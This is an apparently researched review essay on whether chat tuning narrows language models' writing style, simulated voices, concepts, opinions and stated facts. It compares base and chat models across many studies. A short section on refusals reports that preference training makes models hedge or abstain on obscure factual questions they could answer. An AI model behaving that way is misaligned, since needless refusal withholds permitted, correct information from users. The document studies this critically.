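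The average for headers comes almost entirely from one model, OLMo 1B Instruct, which used them at about 2,100 times the reference rate. That figure is so high because headers are about 800 times rarer in the Dolma sample than in the Pile sample. The same model's rate would be only about 2.6 times the rate in the Pile sample.

The reference collections also contain many kinds of document, while the models wrote only essays, so the ratios partly measure how essays differ from other text. The Pile, for instance, includes a lot of program code, which is full of semicolons. Mahapatra recognises this problem, calls it context shift, and considers it the main source of the extreme ratios. Human essays on the same 15 topics would have been a better baseline.

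The argument about chat tuning is based on a separate comparison of four pairs of models. The table shows the ratio of each feature's rate in the model's output to its rate in the reference text, averaged over the 24 features. A ratio of 1 would mean the rates are the same.

| Model pair | Base | Chat | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
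| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

The average ratio more than doubled in three of the four pairs, but none of the differences is statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that tuning has no effect. The test was too imprecise to support that conclusion. The features vary so widely that a few extreme ones can dominate an average, which makes even large differences hard to detect. The Mistral pair also compares version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the chat model.

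The paper's two main findings are compatible, because models can differ greatly from their pretraining text when they write essays whether or not they have been chat-tuned. But the large ratios are averages over both base and chat models, so they don't measure the effect of tuning, and the estimates from the four pairs are too imprecise to rule out an effect. Mahapatra's account of where the style originates is inconsistent, since he places it both "later in the pipeline" and "upstream of alignment".

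One result suggests that part of the style predates chat tuning. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" more than any other model, at nearly 180 times the reference rate. Its pretraining text may have included essays by earlier chat models, although Mahapatra did not test this. As more chat-model writing appears online, newer base models may reproduce more of its style, which would make the difference between base and chat models look smaller.

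Mahapatra also pretrained small models with an extra term that rewards them for spreading probability more evenly over possible next tokens. He considers the strongest setting the best and reports that it brought the average ratio closer to 1 than any commercial model's. But this setting also raised perplexity from 48 to 787, which means the model predicted text very poorly, so its average near 1 is little evidence of a natural style.

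### Imitating Reddit users

Having a chat model write as a range of different people tests whether it can write in different voices, which changes in average word use can't show. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue that base models are better suited to this task. Pretraining text comes from a vast number of writers, so a base model learns a mixture of their voices and uses the preceding text to predict which ones are likely to come next, while chat tuning aims to produce one consistent assistant.

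Kang and colleagues took 1,024 Reddit discussions and had models write the next comment as a particular user, eight times for each discussion. The table shows two scores for six pairs of models. The Vendi score is the effective number of different comments out of eight. MAUVE uses embeddings to compare all of a model's comments with all of the real ones, and a score of 1 means the two collections are indistinguishable.

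| Model | Vendi, base | Vendi, chat | MAUVE, base | MAUVE, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.39 | 4.76 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 6.20 | 5.08 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.47 | 4.42 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6.40 | 4.12 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.47 | 3.46 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.35 | 3.33 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The base model wrote more varied comments in every pair. The base models' comments as a whole were also more like real ones, as measured by MAUVE, which suggests that the variety wasn't just nonsense.

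Perplexity shows the same pattern. The chat version of Qwen2.5 14B had a perplexity of 32 on real comments and under 3 on its own comments, while the base version had 13 on real comments and 16 on its own. The chat model gave high probability to a kind of comment that real users seldom write.

The gap in Vendi scores may be larger than the table suggests, because Kang and colleagues removed exact duplicates before scoring. But some of the gap could come from the prompts, which differed between the two kinds of model. The base models saw only the discussion, followed by the user's name. The chat models were also instructed to simulate that user, and their prompts used the chat format, which Yun and colleagues found to reduce variety by itself.

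When the models wrote messages as chatbot users, the chat version of Mistral Small had more varied wording than its base version, with a Self-BLEU of 0.06 compared with 0.09, but it was less diverse by Vendi score, at 5.54 compared with 5.98.

Voice also includes how much a speaker says at once. In another test, models played customers planning a trip, each with a private list of preferences. Human customers mentioned an average of 0.9 preferences per message, base models between 0.9 and 1.2, and chat models between 2.8 and 6.6. When the travel assistant opened one conversation by asking how the customer was, the human and the base model gave short, polite replies, while the chat model immediately asked for Covid-friendly places with outdoor seating. Kang and colleagues note that the chat models tended to repeat the exact wording of their lists, which made their preferences easier to detect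 and inflated the count.

Kang and colleagues then had a base model write several candidate comments and a chat model choose one without changing it. When the chat version of Qwen3 14B chose among comments by its base version, the Vendi score was 5.57, compared with 3.33 when the chat version wrote the comments itself. Choosing reduced diversity a little, but most of the loss occurred when the chat model wrote the comments.

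However, a model's style is not completely fixed. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth had sixteen models complete existing dialogues, compared the results with the original human replies, and found that the models strongly adapted to the style of the conversation. This is compatible with the Reddit results, since a model can pick up a user's slang and still write nearly the same comment eight times.

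### Do different companies' models share a voice?

Kang and colleagues also refer to an "artificial hivemind" effect, in which chat models consistently use the same assistant-like language. If models from different companies sound alike, people who switch between them gain less variety than they might expect. This similarity alone doesn't show that chat tuning caused it, because companies pretrain their models on overlapping web text and the base models may already be alike.

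Figures from Juzek and colleagues suggest that base models already overuse many of the same words, at least in scientific writing. Seven words are among the ten most overused in both the base version of Google's Gemma 3 4B and the base version of Falcon 3 7B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi: "that", "be", "the", "result", "suggest", "also" and "than". Chat tuning can't have caused this overlap, though always choosing the most likely token probably increased it.

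Chat tuning could still make models more alike, especially when developers train on answers from other companies' models, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3. To measure the effect, researchers would need to give the same prompts to several companies' base and chat models and check whether the chat models resemble one another more than the base models do.

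## Do chat models express fewer concepts and viewpoints?

Suppose 100 people say which colour they associate with the word "obligation", and half say grey and half say blue. Fifty people might firmly think of grey and 50 of blue, or all 100 might be undecided and pick one of the two at random. People hold different ideas from one another only in the first case. Asking everyone again would distinguish the two cases, because people with firm associations would repeat their answers and about half of the undecided people would change theirs.

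Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) use the term conceptual diversity for differences between individuals' ideas. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, they tested whether language models can imitate a population with such differences, and whether preference training makes the models worse at it.

### Colour associations

In an earlier experiment, people saw 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation", and picked the colour they most associated with each from 88 samples. Everyone did this twice. Murthy and colleagues had each model simulate 150 subjects, each answering twice per word with a six-digit web colour code. To make the subjects differ, the researchers either raised the temperature or put a different text before the question for each subject.

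They measured the distance between colours in CIELAB, a colour system in which distances approximate how different two colours look. The within-person distance is the distance between one subject's two answers. The between-person distance is the average distance between different subjects' answers. The score for a word is then

d = average over subjects of |within − between| / √2

The human average was 15.82, which corresponds to a gap of about 22 units between the two distances. Every model scored lower.

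Because the formula takes the absolute value of each person's gap before averaging, undecided people can score as highly as people who disagree. If grey and blue are 40 units apart, the between-person distance is about 20 in both of the groups above. The within-person distance is 0 for a firm person and either 0 or 40 for an undecided person, so everyone's gap is 20 and both groups score 14.1. Averaging the within-person distances first would correctly give the undecided group a score of 0.

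In Murthy and colleagues' plots of the averaged distances, the within-person distance is generally smaller than the between-person distance for people, while the two are nearly equal for the models at every setting. So the models lack human-like disagreement, but a small difference in score between two models could come from uncertainty alone.

### Counting concepts

In the other task, subjects judged which of two things is more like a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The task covered ten animals and ten American politicians, which gives 36 questions about each animal or politician. A clustering method called a Chinese restaurant process then sorted the subjects into groups with similar answers. The method favours fewer groups but doesn't fix the number in advance, so it adds a group only when some subjects' answers differ consistently. The score is the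 estimated probability that a population holds more than one concept of a word.

For people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models scored far lower, and they generally didn't show more variety for politicians than for animals. Two people agreed about half the time, and two of a model's simulated subjects agreed no more often than that. The differences between simulated subjects were mostly random variation around a single concept.

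Murthy and colleagues compared five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. They plotted each pair's scores without printing the values, so the table gives only the direction of the change after preference training.

| Comparison model | Preference-trained model | Colour associations | Number of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | Starling | Similar or lower | Mostly lower |
| Mistral Instruct | Zephyr (Mistral) | Similar or lower | Mostly lower |
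| Gemma Instruct | Zephyr (Gemma) | Similar or lower, except when temperature varied | No consistent fall |
| Tulu 2 | Tulu 2 DPO | No usable comparison | Mostly lower |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat | No usable comparison | No usable comparison |

Across all models, preference training lowered the estimated probability of multiple concepts by about 8 percentage points. It lowered the colour score by about 0.5, which is small compared with the human average of 15.82 if the regression used the same units. A few of the comparison models reached the human level on the concept task, contrary to the claim in the paper's summary that no model did.

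Four of the five comparison models had already been instruction-tuned, so the study mainly measures the effect of preference training, not of chat tuning as a whole. Llama 2 was the only base model, and Murthy and colleagues dropped it from both tasks because at least 70% of its answers were invalid, which left no comparison with a base model. Llama 2 Chat was also the only model trained on human preferences, so the remaining pairs all show the effect of AI-generated preferences. The Zephyr pairs don't fully isolate that effect, because Zephyr's developers started from the Mistral and Gemma base models rather than the Instruct versions, and the models in each pair therefore also differ in their SFT data.

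### Do personas restore the differences?

To simulate many people with one model, researchers usually describe a different person in each prompt. Murthy and colleagues gave each person a race, gender, home town, age and job. As controls, they used the opening sentence of a random Wikipedia article and the same sentence with its words shuffled.

The irrelevant and shuffled sentences increased the diversity scores more than the personas did. This is a poor result for personas, since a sentence about an unrelated topic contains no information about how people differ. It also fits the weakness in the colour score, because confusing text could raise the score by making a model's answers less certain. The irrelevant and shuffled sentences also produced more invalid answers, as did high temperatures.

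Personas did help with some words. For "skin", Gemma Instruct, OpenChat and Starling with personas all gave a wider range of skin tones than the human participants, who mostly chose light ones.

### Survey opinions

Opinion polls allow a more direct test of viewpoints because they record how opinion is actually divided. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls of Americans by the Pew Research Center. They gave them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared the probability of each answer with the share of people who had chosen it. For one question, the score is

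score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of answers. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps along the answer scale that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose half the public answers "a great deal" and half "not at all" on a four-step scale. A model that always gives the answer next to "a great deal" has W = 1.5 and a score of 0.5.

Santurkar and colleagues scored how closely models' answers matched those of different groups of Americans. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.77 with both very conservative and very liberal people. The RLHF model text-davinci-003 scored 0.66 with very conservative people and 0.71 with very liberal people, so it leaned towards liberals but matched both groups less well than davinci did. It matched them less well because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, and it gave Joe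 Biden an approval rating above 99%. Its answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates but left out the disagreement within those groups. AI21's tuned model stayed much closer to the company's base models. Telling models which group to represent raised most scores a little, but the models still matched some groups better than others.

These models are now several years old, and davinci is as doubtful a baseline for text-davinci-003 as it was for text-davinci-002. The score also needs cautious interpretation, because a model can do well on questions that divide people just by spreading its probability evenly across the answers. The small base model ada scored higher than davinci for all five ideological groups, although it was the only model that didn't generally improve when prompted to represent a particular group.

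Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked the chat model OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct to state percentages for questions from the World Values Survey, then ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their answers matched the model's percentages. Mongolia came second, even though the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Both the Mongolians' answers and the model's percentages were spread almost evenly across the options. It is therefore useful for such studies to also report how well a uniform guess scores.

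### Giving opinions and describing them

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compares matched base and chat models and also reports that baseline. It separates two tasks that earlier studies often mixed. In emulation, a model answers as one person after another, and researchers add up the answers. In estimation, the model states what percentage of a population would choose each option.

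The questions were 59 economics items from a Pew survey, asked about Americans in general and about six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants. For emulation, the models answered in their own words, and another model matched each reply to one of the survey's options. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers, so lower is better. A uniform guess has a distance of 0.582.

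| Model pair | Emulation, base | Emulation, chat | Estimation, base | Estimation, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Every base model emulated participants better than its chat version did. Two of the three chat models did worse than a uniform guess, even though Grief-Albert and colleagues raised the chat models' temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. However, the base models were at best modestly better than a uniform guess on a measure that ignores the order of the options, with average errors of 0.248 to 0.274 compared with 0.271 for the guess. The prompts also differed, since the base models continued an interview transcript and the chat models followed an instruction to play a participant.

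Chat models also exaggerated the differences between groups. The distance between two groups' answers was about twice as large as in the real survey, compared with about 70% as large in the base models. Losing variety within each group can cause this exaggeration. If 60% of one group and 40% of another support a tax, the groups differ by 20 percentage points. A model that gives every member their group's majority view makes the groups differ by 100 points. A chat model's simulated population can therefore be sharply divided, with very few people who disagree with their own group.

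Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers vary little when it simulates members of a group. They had it answer Pew questions as people described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. In 57 of 100 sampled combinations of person and question, it gave the same answer in all 50 attempts. A description such as "white woman in her fifties, with a degree, who votes Democrat" fits many people who don't all agree, even if any one of them might well answer that consistently.

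The resulting populations matched the real survey poorly. Their average distance from the survey was 0.46, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. When GPT-4o estimated the percentages directly, the distance was 0.22. Estimating still did better when the personas were sampled to match the survey's actual respondents.

Grief-Albert and colleagues don't establish which stage of training harms emulation. Jang and colleagues provide indirect evidence from a test that told models to choose among options with stated probabilities. In the OLMo 2 family, the average distance from those probabilities rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. More training alone doesn't explain this, because a version of Qwen2.5 7B with trillions of extra tokens of pretraining, mostly for programming, had an average distance of 0.17, compared with 0.20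 for the original base model and 0.54 for the chat model. But following stated probabilities is a different task from expressing a range of opinions, and each stage could affect the two differently.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models match human answers from 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas and economic choices. On a scale where 0 is a uniform guess and 100 is a perfect match, Qwen2.5 72B scored 13 as a base model and 28 as a chat model. Hu and colleagues measured emulation in the base models, using their answer probabilities, but estimation in the chat models, which they asked to state percentages. The chat models' higher scores therefore don't show that they would give a wider range of answers themselves. Even with the chat models estimating, instruction tuning raised scores only on questions where people mostly agreed, and lowered them where people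 were divided.

A model's estimates of how opinion is divided can conflict with its own answers. Liu and colleagues tested three large chat models answering as members of particular groups. For 37% of the survey questions, the answer to which a model assigned the highest percentage was not the one it was most likely to choose. Compared with real opinion, the stated percentages were slightly more evenly spread and the answer probabilities were far more concentrated. A chat model may therefore describe a disagreement accurately but still take the same side whenever it answers.

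### Default collapse and steerability loss

The survey results combine two problems. A model may favour one view when nobody asks for a particular one, which *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) calls default collapse, or it may fail to adopt another view on request, which the paper calls steerability loss. A model with a strong default can still switch views when asked.

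Dierking and colleagues tested whether training on one side of a disagreement causes both effects. Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to defend your view against a team leader or defer to the leader's experience. The questions cover psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of culture, including individualism versus collectivism and attitudes to uncertainty. For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, which made 12 training runs per model. They used all questions about work and family only for testing.

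Besides the default, they measured two abilities. A question counted as steerable if the model chose the right answer for each side when told to follow it. It counted as recognised if the model could say which answer expressed each side. A model that gives the same answer regardless of the instruction scores zero on both, not 50%. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 on questions it hadn't seen in training.

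| Share of questions | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After further training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows either side when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the answer for either side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The losses were about as large on work and family as on other topics, so the model had learned a general preference, not just answers to particular questions. Steerability also fell quickly, to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 training steps.

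Dierking and colleagues then trained the narrowed models only to recognise which answer matched which side. This restored steerability and mostly left the default in place, which suggests that a model can keep a strong default without losing the ability to change sides. The result doesn't prove that a failure to recognise the matching answer caused the loss of steerability, because the recognition questions closely resembled the steering instructions, and half of them rewarded the model for picking the answer that earlier training had discouraged.

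In a smaller experiment with political survey questions, steerability and recognition also did not always change together. One-sided training reduced steerability from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training again improved both.

The multiple-choice results exaggerate how much the models lost. When Llama 3.1 answered in its own words, another model rated its position from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and 7 was full support for the side it was told to take. When it was told to argue against the side it had been trained to favor, its average rating fell from 6.28 before training to 5.12 after. The trained model almost never chose the opposing side's answer from a list, but it could still argue for that side, though less strongly than before.

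Preference training produced the same two effects, though not always together. With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, default collapse was almost complete at every KL weight tested. Steerability and recognition both stayed above 80% at a weight of 2, but fell below 25% at the much looser weight of 0.05. In RLHF runs on Llama 3.1 with a very weak penalty, the default collapsed as far when preferences favoured one side only 75% of the time as when they were unanimous.

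Developers don't normally train a model on one side of a single disagreement, as this experiment did, and Dierking and colleagues say their setup isn't meant to describe released models. The experiment shows that one-sided training can make a model less steerable, but it doesn't measure how much ordinary chat tuning does so. GPT-4.1 mini was also already a chat model before the experiment, so its results don't measure a change from a base model. For released models, Dierking and colleagues cite Sorensen and colleagues (2026), who found instruction-tuned models less steerable than their base versions across a broad range of tasks.

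### When is a narrow default intended?

Matching public opinion is the right aim for a simulated survey, but often not for an assistant. Santurkar and colleagues point out that a model that matched everyone's views would also reproduce racist ones. An assistant that picked its opinions at random in proportion to a poll would still give each user only one, with no hint of the others. Developers may also reasonably want the same answer every time to a request for help with a crime, or to a question with a well-established answer.

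A default on a matter of taste or values can also be harmless if users can change it. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until the user says they are vegan. If the assistant then keeps suggesting chicken, or offers vegan dishes that are noticeably worse, steerability loss has made it less useful to that person.

Being able to steer a model toward other viewpoints doesn't help users who don't know to ask for them. Someone who wants advice about caring for an elderly parent may not realise that the assistant has put personal independence ahead of family duty, and so may not ask for the other view. A default answer that sets out both considerations would show them that people can reasonably disagree.

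Developers could also decide how often each view should appear. Dierking and colleagues propose adding a second penalty to RLHF, which grows as the mix of views in a model's answers moves away from a chosen target. If r is a view's share under ordinary RLHF and q is its target share, then in theory its new share is proportional to

r^(1−α) × q^α

where α runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the strength of the new penalty. If ordinary RLHF splits two views 99 to 1 and the target is an even split, an α of 0.5 gives about 91 to 9. Within each view, the relative probabilities of different answers stay as RLHF left them.

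In two early tests, the method moved the mix of views on one cultural dimension closer to its target while training rewarded one side of a different dimension. To save computation, it measures the mix across all relevant prompts together rather than for each prompt. A model could therefore meet the target by always favouring independence in questions about work and duty in questions about family, so anyone asking about an elderly parent would get only the duty side.

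## Do chat models state a narrower range of facts?

Researchers can check a fact against a reference work, which they can't do with an opinion or a plot. But they first have to decide what it means for a model to have a fact. Suppose a chat model describes a small town without mentioning a serious flood that once happened there. The model may never have learned about the flood. It may have learned about it but fail to give the date when asked. Or it may give the date correctly when asked but still leave the flood out of every description.

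Chat tuning could make a model volunteer fewer facts, meaning that it mentions fewer without being asked. The model could still store the same facts in its weights in some form and recall them when asked directly. Most tests of factual knowledge ask questions with one right answer, so they measure recall and show little about what a model volunteers.

### Counting facts, including unseen ones

To measure how many facts a model volunteers, researchers sample many answers on a topic and have another model split them into single claims, such as "the town has an abbey". They merge claims that mean the same thing and count the distinct ones. The count depends on the size of the sample, because common facts appear in the first few answers and rare ones may take thousands. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) shows that if the frequencies of different meanings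 follow a simple version of Zipf's law, a sample of ten answers will probably miss at least one meaning whenever there are more than four.

Ecologists have the same problem with species. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts how Fisher, Corbet and Williams used the species that barely appeared in a sample to learn about those that didn't appear at all. The Chao1 estimator turns this idea into a formula:

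estimated total = S + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

S is the number of distinct items seen, and f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of items seen exactly once and exactly twice. Suppose a model's descriptions of the town contain 20 distinct facts, of which 8 appear once and 4 appear twice. The estimate is 20 + 64/8 = 28, so the model would probably mention about eight more facts if sampling continued. If every fact had appeared many times, f₁ would be zero and the estimate would be 20.

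Chao1 is best read as a minimum, since a model could state many facts so rarely that they don't appear in the sample. Other estimators give different estimates. If the 20 facts came up 60 times in total, a formula in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* gives 20 × 60 / (60 − 8), or about 23.

Researchers need to remove false claims before they apply any of these formulas. Invented details seldom recur in the same form, so most of them count as items seen once, and Chao1 squares the number of such items. Adding four invented claims to the example raises S to 24 and f₁ to 12, which increases the estimate by 14, to 24 + 144/8 = 42. Otherwise, a base model that invents details could appear to have more factual knowledge than an accurate chat model. Counting two wordings of one fact as separate facts inflates the estimate in the same way.

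In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested chat models with a procedure called KnowSum, which checks answers against reference sources. They asked the models 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems, discarded any name they couldn't find in those sources, and merged names that led to the same page. GPT-4o named 702 different theorems and the older GPT-3.5 named 868. However, GPT-4o had the higher estimated total when theorems the models hadn't named were included, with 1,189 compared with 1,064 for GPT-3.5.

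Those totals are rough because they predict what would appear in 100 times as many requests. KnowSum's estimator comes from *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015), which shows that a sample of n observations supports extrapolation only to a further sample about log n times as large. For 600,000 theorem names, that is about 13 times as large. The totals also cover only theorems that the models would eventually name in response to that prompt, not all the theorems they have stored.

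### Claims about 155 topics

The largest study of the facts models state in open-ended responses is by Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, which first appeared as *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*. They tested 27 models on 155 topics, including the Berlin Wall, K-pop and the Ethiopian Civil War. For each topic, every model received 200 different requests, such as a request for an essay, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. It answered each request once from its weights alone and once with passages from web pages in the prompt. The models produced 1.7 million responses in total, which another model split into 70 million claims.

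Wright and colleagues treated two claims as the same only if each implied the other, because embeddings can place opposite claims close together. They then computed the effective number of distinct claims with the Vendi score formula, replacing the eigenvalues with each distinct claim's share of the total.

Comparing equal numbers of claims favours a repetitive model, because a sample of 10,000 claims may include nearly everything it says about a topic but only part of what a varied model says. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated each sample's coverage, the probability that the model's next claim is already in the sample. They then cut every model's sample down to the lowest coverage that any model reached.

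As a baseline, the study split up to 40 Google results for each topic into claims in the same way. The search results averaged 3,110 effective claims per topic, about 19% more than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. The true gap is probably larger because the search samples often had lower coverage than the models' samples. Giving models web passages raised their diversity considerably. Newer models were more diverse than older ones in every family except Qwen, and small models had about 400 more effective claims than large ones.

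None of the 27 models was a base model, so the study can't show whether chat tuning narrowed the range of claims. The comparison with search doesn't settle this either, because forty web pages have many authors, and a base model might also produce a narrower range of claims than they do.

Wright and colleagues did not check whether the claims were true. Small models generally make more factual errors, so some of their extra claims may be mistakes. About 14% of the unmerged claims that the team reviewed should also have been merged into an existing group. The scores do give long answers one advantage, because each can list several facts even if the model repeats itself from one answer to the next.

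A model can also give one correct answer to a question and omit others. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on obscure facts with more than one documented account. The three strongest models gave at least one documented account more than 97% of the time. But the best open-weight model gave all the documented accounts only 52% of the time, and open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged about 5%. A test that accepts any correct answer would miss most of these omissions.

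### Facts that models store but don't state

If chat tuning removed facts from a model's weights, the model could no longer state them. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for evidence of this in the base, SFT and final chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They had a model judge whether a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", was true, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each token. They then replaced the activations at one position with the corresponding activations from a true statement about Paris. If the swap moved the model's answer from false towards true, they concluded that the position held relevant knowledge.

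The positions were nearly the same before and after chat tuning. For Llama, the correlation between the base model's map and each tuned model's map was about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Activations from the base model also worked when Du and colleagues inserted them into the tuned models, but activations from the tuned models often failed in the base model. They concluded that chat tuning keeps the base model's representations of facts and adds new ones.

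This is evidence against a widespread loss of knowledge, but only weak evidence about rare facts. The statements were simple, and the maps averaged over many of them and set weak values to zero, so they might not show the loss of a few facts. Judging whether a statement is true is also easier than producing a missing name.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured the gap between what a model stores and what it produces. They asked three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a particular book or which company made a vehicle, and drew 1,000 answers to each at temperature 1. They also trained a small classifier to recognise correct answers from the model's activations, using separate questions. They defined knowledge of a fact as

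K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same code. The candidates included two right answers and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Its probabilities ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, while the classifier ranked all eight correctly. Across all models and questions, the classifier's K was on average 40% higher than the best score from the models' output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

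On about 7% of questions, the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one. Counting distinct answers would miss these facts, and Chao1 would have little chance of detecting them. But Gekhman and colleagues tested only chat models. Base models may have as many facts they almost never produce, so the gap can't be attributed to chat tuning.

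Larger models also fail to recall facts that they appear to store. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the preceding text from the article. By this standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25–33% without reasoning first. Popular facts were only a few percentage points more likely to be stored than rare ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points.

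The definitions may account for part of these gaps. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if the model answered all four questions about it. Suppose a model has an independent 90% chance of success on each test and question for a popular fact, and an 80% chance for a rare one. It would appear to store 99% of popular facts and 96% of rare ones, but to recall only 66% and 41%. Calderon and colleagues did not compare the models with base versions, so their results don't show whether chat tuning contributes to the failures.

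### Base and chat models on the same questions

The most direct comparison comes from a competition where models had to state facts without looking them up. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) compared the base and chat versions of four models. In one test, they asked for the areas of 100 places, using several wordings and sampling each 8 to 12 times. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 5% of the true area. The table shows the percentage of places for which the most frequent answer was correct, and the percentage for which at least one answer was correct.

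| Model | Most frequent answer correct, base | Most frequent answer correct, chat | Correct at least once, base | Correct at least once, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88 | 58 | 95 | 69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72 | 32 | 84 | 47 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72 | 64 | 82 | 77 |
| Mistral Nemo | 71 | 66 | 90 | 87 |

In the "most frequent answer" columns, both versions continued the same kind of unfinished sentence, such as "The area of X is", so the chat template can't explain the difference. Greater certainty after chat tuning can't explain it alone either, because it would have left each model's most frequent answer unchanged. For the two Gemma 3 models, that answer often changed from a correct area to a wrong one.

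The last column is less clear because it is attributed to the chat format in the paper's table but to the unfinished sentences in the text. For Gemma 2 and Mistral Nemo, the differences in the last two columns are five and three places out of 100, which could easily be chance.

Khalil and Mourad then ran their full competition system, which also covered stadium capacities, borders, stock exchanges, places of death and award winners. Replacing the base weights with the chat weights lowered the overall score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.085 for both Gemma 3 models and 0.016 for Mistral Nemo, but did not lower it for Gemma 2. The loss therefore depends on how developers tune a particular model, and four pairs of base and chat models are too few to show how common it is.

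The task of listing award winners comes closest to testing factual range, because some awards have hundreds of recipients and missing and false names both lower the score. The base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.34 and the chat version scored 0.27. But the two versions were run with different prompts and methods of choosing answers, and the test covered only ten awards. The competition also asked for complete lists, so it measured recall rather than what the models state unprompted.

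Experiments with supervised fine-tuning suggest how models could lose recall. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025), Llama models trained on 1,920 examples answered factual questions up to 14% worse than models trained on 240. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that training a model on new facts can make it lose facts it had already learned.

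In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), SFT on a specialised subject reduced the share of exactly correct answers on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 65% to 44%. Scores on multiple-choice tests stayed about the same, which suggests that the training impaired recall more than stored knowledge. But those tests used different questions, so they don't show that the model still recognised the answers it failed to give on TriviaQA.

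### Refusals

A chat model can also state fewer facts because it declines to answer. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of earlier work, reports that preference training teaches models to hedge or abstain on obscure questions to avoid the penalty for being wrong. The user loses something only when the model would have answered correctly, because the output then omits a fact that was available in the base model.

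Few of the studies measure how often this happens. Du and colleagues found that the Llama chat model refused 98% of harmful requests, compared with 21% for the base model, while both answered almost all ordinary requests. But these requests were general instructions, not questions about obscure people or places. In the Wikipedia test by Calderon and colleagues, partial answers, refusals and unverifiable answers together made up less than 5% of responses. Refusals therefore probably explain little of the failed recall in that test, although the prompts told the models to give only an answer, which may have discouraged them from abstaining.

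Khalil and Mourad don't report how often the chat models declined to give an area, so some of the correct answers Gemma 3 lost could have become refusals and others wrong numbers. In other parts of the competition, declining was sometimes correct, since a living person has no place of death.

### The missing comparison

There is little direct evidence on whether chat tuning narrows the range of facts a model states without being asked for them. Wright and colleagues measured such claims but did not test base models. Khalil and Mourad included base models, but their study measured recall. A study combining the two approaches could test the Olmo 3 checkpoints on several hundred topics, ranging from famous to obscure.

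In one test, every checkpoint would continue the same opening of an encyclopedia article. In a second, the chat models would answer ordinary requests in their chat template. Both tests would run at several temperatures.

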